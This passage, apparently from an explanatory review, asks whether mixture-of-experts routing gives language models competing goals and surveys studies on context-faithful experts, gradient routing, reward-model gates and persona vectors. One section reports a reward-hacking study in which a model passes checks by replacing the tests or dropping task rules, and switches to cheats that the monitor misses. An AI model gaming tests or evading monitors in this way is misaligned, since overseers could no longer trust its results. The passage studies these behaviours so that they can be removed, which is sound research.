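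Bai and colleagues retrained only the routers on tasks of this kind and left the experts and attention unchanged. They identified the experts that the retrained routers selected most often and called them context-faithful. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the passage rose from 28.1 to 76.4 percent in OLMoE and from 16.3 to 64.1 percent in Mixtral. On a simpler set of false statements, OLMoE's share rose from 24.1 to 100 percent.

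The experts hadn't changed, so selecting different ones was enough to produce very different answers. General knowledge also declined less than in the sycophancy study. Retraining the routers on NQ-Swap lowered OLMoE's MMLU score only from 50.5 to 48.0, whereas retraining the whole model lowered it to 32.1. Of all the routing experiments, this one comes closest to passing the redirection test.

But much of the improvement may be unrelated to the conflict. On SQuAD, where the passages are ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, OLMoE's exact matches rose more, from 26.6 to 80.5 percent. Before retraining, its SQuAD answers scored 49.4 on a measure that gives credit for partial matches, so many probably contained the right words along with others. Retraining the routers may have taught the model to copy short answers from the passage. It also raised OLMoE's accuracy from 56.6 to 89.0 percent on a test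 that doesn't depend on a supplied passage.

To check that the context-faithful experts mattered, Bai and colleagues set their routing weights to zero in the retrained models. Exact matches on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2 percent in OLMoE and 44.2 percent in MiniCPM-MoE, a model with eight experts per layer. Disabling the same number of originally selected experts did less harm. But the retrained routers relied most heavily on the disabled context-faithful experts, so a large drop was likely whatever those experts did. It would help to know what the model answered instead. A switch from "Paul" to "Neil Armstrong" would suggest that the experts had influenced which of two sources the model used, while an incoherent answer would suggest general damage.

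The effect also seems to pass through attention. With the retrained routers, OLMoE's middle and later layers attended more to the passage, especially to the answer within it. Across versions with different numbers of retrained layers, this extra attention to the answer correlated at 0.95 with the gain in exact matches. The selected experts may therefore change the hidden states so that later attention heads attend more to the passage. In that case, the model would need these experts to use the document, but as an aid to reading it.

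### A conflict of sources

"Paul" and "Neil Armstrong" are competing answers to one question, so the example comes close to meeting the conflict test. But the model uses both the passage and its memory for the same aim, which is to answer that question. Similarly, if a thermometer and a weather forecast disagree, someone deciding whether to wear a coat has conflicting evidence about the weather, not conflicting aims. Choosing between two such sources is closer to how the brain weights controllers by reliability than to a choice between food and water.

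The same prompt may also create a conflict of goals, because it contains both a request for the "correct" answer and an instruction to rely on the passage. A model that detected that the passage was false could not both tell the truth and follow the instruction. Researchers could test which kind of conflict the routing responds to by varying the credibility of the passage and the purpose of the answer separately. They could attribute the passage to an encyclopedia or a novel while keeping the task the same, then keep the source fixed and request an answer for either a summary of the passage or a history book. If routing changed only with credibility, it would be tracking which source to trust. If it changed with purpose, that would be better evidence of sensitivity to goals, provided the wording was well matched.

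Bai and colleagues changed the model's preference by training, so their experiment doesn't test whether a router responds to priorities while the model is in use. The patterns of context-faithful experts also clustered by dataset, which makes it less likely that one fixed set of experts represents faithfulness to context. But routers retrained on one dataset improved performance on the others, so they learned something more general than a single task.

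### Activating two experts at once

If two experts were rival drives, they should interfere with each other when both are active. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes the most direct experiment on this, using a model with a nonstandard router. The router reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers and scales them to length 1, which places the token on a sphere, rather than scoring the experts directly from the hidden state. Each expert also has a position on the sphere, called its centroid, and the router selects the four experts whose centroids are closest in angle to the token. The experts are also much simpler than usual, because each responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes along one other.

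The researchers activated an expert by shifting the token's position toward the expert's centroid and measured the change in the probability of words from that expert's category.

| Pair of experts | Effect of each alone | Effects together |
|---|---|---|
| Time words and place words, both in layer 4 | +567% and +44% | +41% and +35% |
| Time words in layer 4, number words in layer 7 | +567% and +19% | +513% and +18% |

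The expert for time words lost most of its effect when the researchers also activated the expert for place words in the same layer. When they activated experts in different layers, each had nearly the same effect as it had alone.

The interference comes from the method of steering, though it looks like rivalry. Suppose the token's position and two centroids are all at right angles to one another. Shifting the token toward one centroid by a full unit gives it a similarity of 0.71 with that centroid, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting it toward both lowers its similarity with each to 0.58, and may also change its similarity with every other expert in the layer. With a standard router, an experimenter can raise one expert's score directly without changing the others. Two experts would still have to share the available places and routing weight, but this kind of interference need not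 occur.

The near-additive result across layers does not support arbitration either, because the two experts' effects accumulated without requiring a selection between them. Words for times and numbers also go together easily, as in "three years later", so there was little conflict. The evidence comes from one pair of experts within a layer and one pair across layers, in a model with at most 84 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text.

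Single experts in this model did considerably influence its vocabulary. Activating the expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts, and effects were comparable with a standard linear router. For military and legal words, the increases were only about 20 percent. Activating another expert made emotional words such as "upset" 71 percent more likely, but this doesn't show that the model had acquired an emotional disposition, let alone a goal.

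Results vary widely across larger models. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) promoted the experts along paths associated with concepts such as religion. The effect for religion was 7.1 times that of random steering in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.2 times in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but there was no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The study suggests that a concept must have its own path to be steered this way. That may be necessary, but it doesn't explain the size of the effect. All six concepts had distinct paths in OLMoE, while only three did in Qwen1.5-MoE, where steering toward religion worked better.

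### Dilemmas and conflicting instructions

No published study seems to have measured expert routing while a model faces a moral dilemma or conflicting instructions. Such a study would be far more relevant to the drive reading than one about time words or an astronaut's name, because two aims would conflict within the same input.

The closest work on instructions is *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), which examines conflicts between a chatbot operator's system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, and the user's message. Using probes, Zeng found signals of the conflict and the resulting decision early in the network. The model detected conflicts between system and user more strongly than conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority or consensus, but it resolved only the social ones consistently. Information about a conflict can evidently be present without reliably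 determining which side wins. Zeng studied the model's internal representations with probes and steering vectors, so the results don't show what part expert routing might play.

Reblitz-Richardson took a similar approach to moral dilemmas in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), using 300 short scenarios that each set two moral concerns against each other. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of concerns, he trained a probe to tell the dilemmas from neutral text and compared the probe's direction with the directions for the two separate concerns.

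In OLMoE, those two directions accounted for about 12 percent of the dilemma direction, compared with 4.5 percent for pairs of unrelated concerns. The figures for a dense model of similar active size were almost the same, so representing two concerns together doesn't seem to require experts or a router. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the result as a representation of moral tension that the model has not yet resolved. A simpler possibility is that both concerns appear in the hidden state because the text mentions both. Much of the remaining 88 percent may reflect the difference between a story and a plain statement.

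The scenarios could still be used to test routing. Researchers could precede the nurse's story with an instruction to put care before authority or authority before care, ask what she should do, and record which experts are selected during the answer. They could then run each version with the experts selected for the other, leaving the prompts unchanged. If the recommendation changed with the experts and the model could still describe the patient, the protocol and the instruction correctly, loss of information would no longer be a good explanation for the change. The experts would then help determine which concern prevails, though they would still have to pass the outcome test before anyone could call them drives.

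## Modules with separate goals, and goals without modules

A network's division into modules does not determine how its goals are organized. Engineers can make the two match by training each module toward its own outcome. But a network can pursue several goals without a router, and one with many experts can use them all for a single objective.

### Dividing the updates

Gradient routing is a training method that determines which parts of a network each training example can change. It differs from expert routing, which determines which parts run. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace the output a of a chosen component with

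ma + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the error signal that training sends backward. The result always equals a, so m doesn't change the network's output. With m = 1 the example updates the component as usual, and with m = 0 it leaves the component unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues used this method to train an agent on a five-by-five grid with two target squares, Diamond and Ghost, in random positions. They wanted the agent to go to Diamond, but the training process could identify which square it had reached in only some episodes. The agent had a Diamond expert, a Ghost expert and a gating network, and all three received the full state of the grid. The gate set a number Γ between 0 and 1, and the agent combined the Diamond expert's output, weighted by Γ, with the Ghost expert's, weighted by 1 − Γ.

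Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. In episodes where the square could be identified, training updated only the matching expert and taught the gate to favor that expert. In the other episodes, training updated both experts as usual.

After training, the researchers switched off the Ghost expert by setting Γ to 1. The agent then headed for Diamond, even when the training process could not have identified either square. When the training process had a 5 percent chance of identifying each square, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information. One of those methods penalized the agent whenever the training process detected it reaching Ghost. That agent learned to avoid Ghost only when the training process could detect it there, and otherwise went to Ghost if Ghost was closer.

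The two-expert agent does fairly well on the five tests. The Diamond expert finds its square from random starting points, so it steers toward an outcome. The experts satisfy the conflict test because they favor different moves when their squares lie in different directions. Switching off one expert changed the agent's destination but preserved its ability to navigate, although it still walked onto Ghost if that square lay on the shortest path to Diamond. One expert also governs the whole journey when Γ is fixed, but the experimenters kept it in control. The evidence is weakest on the priority test, because both squares earned the same reward and nobody varied the importance of one while keeping the grid the same. The agent has modules with separate goals, but it is unclear whether its gate arbitrates between them.

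Ordinary MoE training sends one shared error signal to all the selected experts, so it lacks the divided updates that produced these modules. When Cloud and colleagues trained the same network without gradient routing, the gate alone did not reliably make the experts specialize. With gradient routing but Γ fixed at 0.5, the experts specialized to some extent early in training, but on average the effect faded. The reward was the same for both squares throughout, so modules can acquire separate goals without separate rewards if each outcome updates a different module.

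### A removable module for cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to every feed-forward block of a trained language model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. A monitor checks each attempt at a task. If the monitor detects cheating, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, training updates both adapters. The researchers delete the forget adapter before using the model.

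In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a dense model, had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 44, 19 and 35 to reach 98. The model returned its solution and the program that tests it, and earned the reward if the test passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number be used once, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

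Penalizing the detected cheats eliminated them, but the model learned to remove the rule instead, which it did in about 26 percent of its attempts. With GRAFT, the model substituted the test in up to 38 percent of attempts while it had both adapters. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in 1.6 percent of attempts, down from 4.7 percent before this training. Its task score rose from 60.2 to 79.2 percent, although elsewhere in the paper Ward and colleagues put the gain at about 16 points instead of 19. Deleting an adapter after ordinary, undivided updates left the cheating rate at about 22 percent, so the improvement depended on how the updates were divided.

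The evidence that the forget adapter passes the outcome test is stronger than for any expert in an ordinary MoE model so far. On a set of programming problems with a similar prompt, the model with both adapters cheated in 39.6 percent of attempts, compared with 11.5 percent for the original model. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its program, a method it could not have learned from the training task. Without the forget adapter, the rate fell to 9.9 percent. The adapter therefore promoted the same result, passing the test without doing the task, by a different method.

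There are two reasons for caution. First, the original model already wrote in the answers in 8.8 percent of its attempts, so the adapter may have strengthened an existing habit. Second, the researchers tried five prompts that differed more from the training prompt, and in four of them the cheating rate with both adapters stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's. If the adapter has a goal, that goal affects behavior mainly on prompts similar to the training prompt.

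Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate solutions to longer programming tasks, about half of which involved cheating. They then explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. After GRAFT, the model never cheated. The untrained model cheated on roughly 30 percent of the tasks, and a model trained without divided updates cheated on roughly 80 percent. This result comes from a single training run. The researchers point out that a model that ignores such an instruction may not be what its users want.

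No router is involved. Both adapters run on every token during ordinary training, and the engineers choose which one to keep. A system can therefore contain modules with different tendencies without arbitrating between them.

### Separate objectives with a gate

A gate does weigh objectives in some reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built one called ArmoRM. It first learned to predict separate ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers then froze this part and trained a gate on pairs of answers in which people or other raters had preferred one to the other. For a prompt x and an answer y, the final score is

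R(x, y) = g<sub>1</sub>(x)r<sub>1</sub>(x, y) + g<sub>2</sub>(x)r<sub>2</sub>(x, y) + …

where r<sub>i</sub> is the score for one objective, after a correction for a bias toward long answers, and g<sub>i</sub> is the weight that the gate gives to that objective. The weights add up to 1. The table shows how they could reverse the ranking of two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.3 |
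| Safety | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

This is the same arithmetic as in the hunger and thirst example. The designers wanted safety to have a large weight on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe answers and a small one on mathematics problems. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, while a conventional reward model with the same underlying network scored 83.6. Some of this gain may come from the detailed ratings rather than the gate, and a benchmark score cannot show whether the gate used the weights its designers intended.

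In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the priorities an explicit part of the training data. Their reward model, designed for chatbots that also process images, has separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o rated sample answers on both and chose weights for the two ratings to suit each question, such as 1 and 0 when only helpfulness mattered or 0.5 and 0.5 for a neutral question. On pairs of answers with clearly different ratings, the reward model agreed with the weighted ranking 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for a version with a single output. Because the labels came from GPT-4o, these figures measure how well the reward model reproduces GPT-4o's priorities, not whether those priorities are sensible.

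These systems have parts that stand for different objectives and weights that depend on which objective matters more, as the drive reading claims an MoE model does. But a reward model only evaluates answers. The chatbot that learns from it receives only the total R, not the separate scores. If the chatbot is an MoE model, all its experts learn from the same total.

### Language models with one expert per objective

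In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) put the separate objectives inside the language model. Each expert is a small addition to a shared model, trained toward one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They then freeze the experts and add a gate that reads the hidden state in every layer and sets the proportions in which that layer mixes the experts. An evolutionary algorithm produces many candidate gates, scores each one on all the objectives, keeps those that no other gate beats overall, and makes altered copies of them for the next round.

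The user's priorities enter only when someone chooses among the finished gates. Suppose the user gives helpfulness a weight μ<sub>1</sub> and harmlessness a weight μ<sub>2</sub>. The system picks the gate with the highest value of

μ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the scores that the gate achieved during training. Two users can therefore send the same prompt, with different priorities, and get different mixtures of experts. This separates priority from wording, as the priority test requires. However, the selection among gates does the arbitrating, and the chosen gate responds only to the hidden state.

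Kong and colleagues also found that the experts' weights should not simply copy the user's priorities. On a summarization task, copying them lost up to 24.7 percent of the attainable value. Even in a system whose experts have separate objectives, a weight of 0.5 on the safety expert doesn't mean that safety has half the priority. Inferring priorities from the routing weights of an ordinary MoE model would be even riskier, because its experts have no known objectives.

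*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) introduces LambdaMix, which adjusts the weights of small added modules, and compares it with stating priorities in the prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix moved the helpfulness score over a range of 1.931 and the harmlessness score over a range of 1.982, compared with 0.300 and 0.379 for prompting. These results suggest that modules can give engineers much finer control over a trade-off, provided the modules were trained for that trade-off. HoE, another method in the comparison, trains an expert for each objective and then a router over them, in three stages.

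### Several goals without a router

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that pursued more than one goal but had no experts. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small calculation all over an image. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

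To test whether this choice was predictable, the researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a decision point. They fitted a simple statistical model using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese. The model predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, while always guessing that it would was right 71.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the network seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked. They conclude that the network has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

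About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze and checked the most probable move at the point of decision. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

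The researchers could also redirect the network by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage. When they set one activation in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing one activation in each of the 11 channels worked slightly better. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.695 on a measure of how likely the network was to move toward the chosen square, compared with 0.647 for the single change. Moving the real cheese to a square was more effective than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

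The edit probably changed where the network located the cheese, not what it was seeking. Turning a cheese-seeking network into a corner-seeking one would be a larger change, and the researchers did not identify the circuits behind the tendency to go to the corner. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can steer toward a target over a whole route, and switch between targets in different contexts, without a router or a separate module for each goal.

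### Traits as directions

Researchers have linked traits in language models to directions in the hidden state. In a 2025 paper, Chen, Arditi and colleagues named such directions "persona vectors" for sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, and what they call evil. They also used the vectors to monitor and control these traits. As with the belief direction in the sycophancy study, each vector is the difference between two averages, and the model doesn't need to have experts. If the average hidden state is (3, 1) for responses that show the trait and (1, 1) for responses that don't, the direction is (2, 0), and adding a multiple of it to the hidden state should strengthen the trait.

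Ward and colleagues used this approach as one of their comparisons. They calculated a direction for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B and added it throughout training, so that the model had less need to learn the tendency itself, then removed it afterward. This reduced but did not eliminate the cheating the model learned, so one direction evidently captures some of the tendency but not all of it. The model also did worse on the task than it did with GRAFT.

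ArmoRM's objectives are also directions. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes tools for examining reward models, notes that ArmoRM calculates its 19 scores from one final hidden state using a matrix with a row for each objective. Leaving aside the correction for length, the gate combines these rows into a single direction that varies with the prompt. The objectives therefore share the whole network until the last step, where each score is a different weighted sum of the hidden state's values.

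A direction can also represent something that has little to do with goals. In another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a dense language model with 303 million parameters learned to represent California mostly in the first entry of its residual stream. The researchers had restricted the training updates from the token "California" in 13 of the model's 20 layers. Changing that one entry made the model write about California, which does not by itself amount to having a goal. For a trait direction, such as the one in the sycophancy study, researchers need to check that an edit changes the tendency itself and not just the model's ability to recognize the relevant situation.

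A dense model can have a tendency to please or to cheat, and engineers can measure and partly control that tendency through the model's hidden state. An MoE model also has a hidden state, so finding such a tendency there is no reason to attribute it to one of the model's experts.

### Modules without goals of their own

A modular network may fail to divide a task among its modules even when the task consists of separate parts. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie studied this with artificial data generated from known rules. They knew which rule applied to each example, so they could compare networks that learned their own routing with networks that were given the correct routing. The networks that learned their routing fell short of what the others achieved. These rules were ways of computing an answer, not goals, but if learned routing often fails to separate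 them, there is little reason to assume that it will separate goals.

Some reward models have nearly the same structure as ArmoRM but no separate objectives. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined models in which 20 experts each score an answer. A router weights the scores according to the prompt, and the model adds up the weighted scores. All 20 experts learn from the same preferences between pairs of answers, with extra training terms that encourage them to differ.

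One of these models, trained with an earlier method, picked the preferred answer in 70.4 percent of pairs from Reddit. For each expert, the researchers selected the pairs on which it had the highest routing weight. On these pairs, the expert alone was right 52.2 percent of the time, barely above chance, and removing it changed the model's choice in only 2.2 percent of cases. On a second dataset, the experts were right 78.3 percent of the time, but removing one changed only 0.6 percent of choices. Wang, Mu and colleagues conclude that a routing weight shows which prompts an expert receives but not how it evaluates the answers.

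They got better results by applying the extra terms to each expert's contribution to the choice instead of its routing weight. On Reddit, the experts were then right on 85.1 percent of the pairs to which they contributed most, and removing one changed 7.2 percent of the choices. The experts had become more informative but still shared one objective, and the researchers warn that an expert may not correspond to any clear preference. In ArmoRM, by contrast, one score stands for honesty because it was trained on honesty ratings.

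The conversion of dense models into MoE models makes the point in a different way. In sparse upcycling, the probable origin of Mixtral, every expert starts as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward block E. If two experts run on a hidden state h and their routing weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, the output of the layer is

w<sub>1</sub>E(h) + w<sub>2</sub>E(h) = E(h)

At the moment of conversion, the new model therefore behaves exactly like the old one, whichever experts the router selects in its thousands of decisions per answer. If the dense model tended to put caution before helpfulness, the converted model does too, and the router isn't the cause. Further training can make the copies diverge, but any goals they then acquire must come from that training.

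Engineers can also split the neurons of a dense block into groups and treat each group as an expert. If every group runs with a weight of 1, their outputs sum to the original output. *MoEfication* (2022) reports that running only 10 to 30 percent of the feed-forward parameters preserved more than 95 percent of performance on various tasks. The conversion can also be temporary. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that its developers upcycle into experts and later merge. It would be odd to say that such a model acquires competing drives when it is upcycled and loses them when it is merged, since the router is mainly a different way of organizing the computation.

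### When training might favor modules with goals

Ordinary training might still produce experts with goals. *Selection processes for subagents*, a blog post presented as rough thoughts, proposes several pressures that might lead a network to develop agent-like parts without anyone designing them. The most relevant is that goals may vary separately. An animal always needs food, but predators come and go. If finding food and escaping predators require different kinds of processing, two subsystems may be easier to acquire than one that handles both. A mutation that damages one subsystem also leaves the other intact, which further favors separation.

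A second argument concerns circuit size. Suppose four goals require four small circuits, and a single circuit for all of them would have to be much larger. A given small circuit fixes fewer of a network's parameters than a given large one, so more parameter settings contain it. Training may then find the four small circuits, along with something that switches between them, before it finds the large one. An MoE layer would seem a natural place for this, since it already has separate experts and a router.

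The third argument is about speed. An animal that meets a predator may not know at first whether to fight or flee. By preparing both responses at once, it can act as soon as it learns how strong the predator is. The post suggests testing this in a network by withholding the decisive information until the last layer, to see whether earlier layers prepare several policies for the last layer to choose from. An MoE router, by contrast, selects experts before they compute anything, so the pressure to act quickly would be more likely to produce rival plans in the hidden state, where a later layer could choose between them, than in the experts of one layer.

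The remaining two proposals depend less on architecture, since both could apply to a dense model. In the first, a network that predicts groups of people might build models of several agents and come to act on them. In the second, a network might perform better if one part looks for flaws in the work of another.

The post reports no experiments, and the available evidence gives its predictions little support. The grid with Diamond and Ghost had two outcomes, two experts and a gate, but without divided updates the experts did not reliably specialize. Separation had little benefit there, since both squares gave the same reward and reaching either one required the same skill, so the result is not a decisive counterexample. The maze network learned its two goals under nearly the opposite conditions to those in the post, because the cheese and the corner were always close together in training and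 nothing required the network to distinguish them.

The argument would apply to an MoE language model only if training rewarded the outcomes of whole answers or longer tasks, since next-token prediction does little to train an expert to steer toward anything beyond the next few words. The objectives would also have to require different processing and vary separately, so that safety sometimes mattered when speed did not, and vice versa. The hidden state would have to indicate which objective currently applied, and the routers would have to respond to that signal consistently enough for the same experts to run throughout a task. Otherwise, what the model learned from each objective would spread over all the experts.

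Load balancing could interfere with the last condition by training routers to ignore the current objective, unless each batch mixes many objectives. Reinforcement learning in post-training comes closer to meeting the other conditions than pre-training does, because it scores complete answers and can use different criteria for different tasks. By that stage, however, prediction training on trillions of tokens has already divided the work among the experts, and the model may reuse that division for a new objective.

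To test whether goals that vary separately push a model to form separate modules, researchers could train two identical MoE models by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Two objectives would always change together for the first model and change independently for the second. The researchers could then force each model to use the experts it normally selects under the other objective. If this made only the second model pursue the other objective, and left its skill intact, separately varying goals would have produced modules that carry them. A dense model trained on the same objectives is needed as a control, because separately varying goals might just as well end up as two directions in one hidden state.
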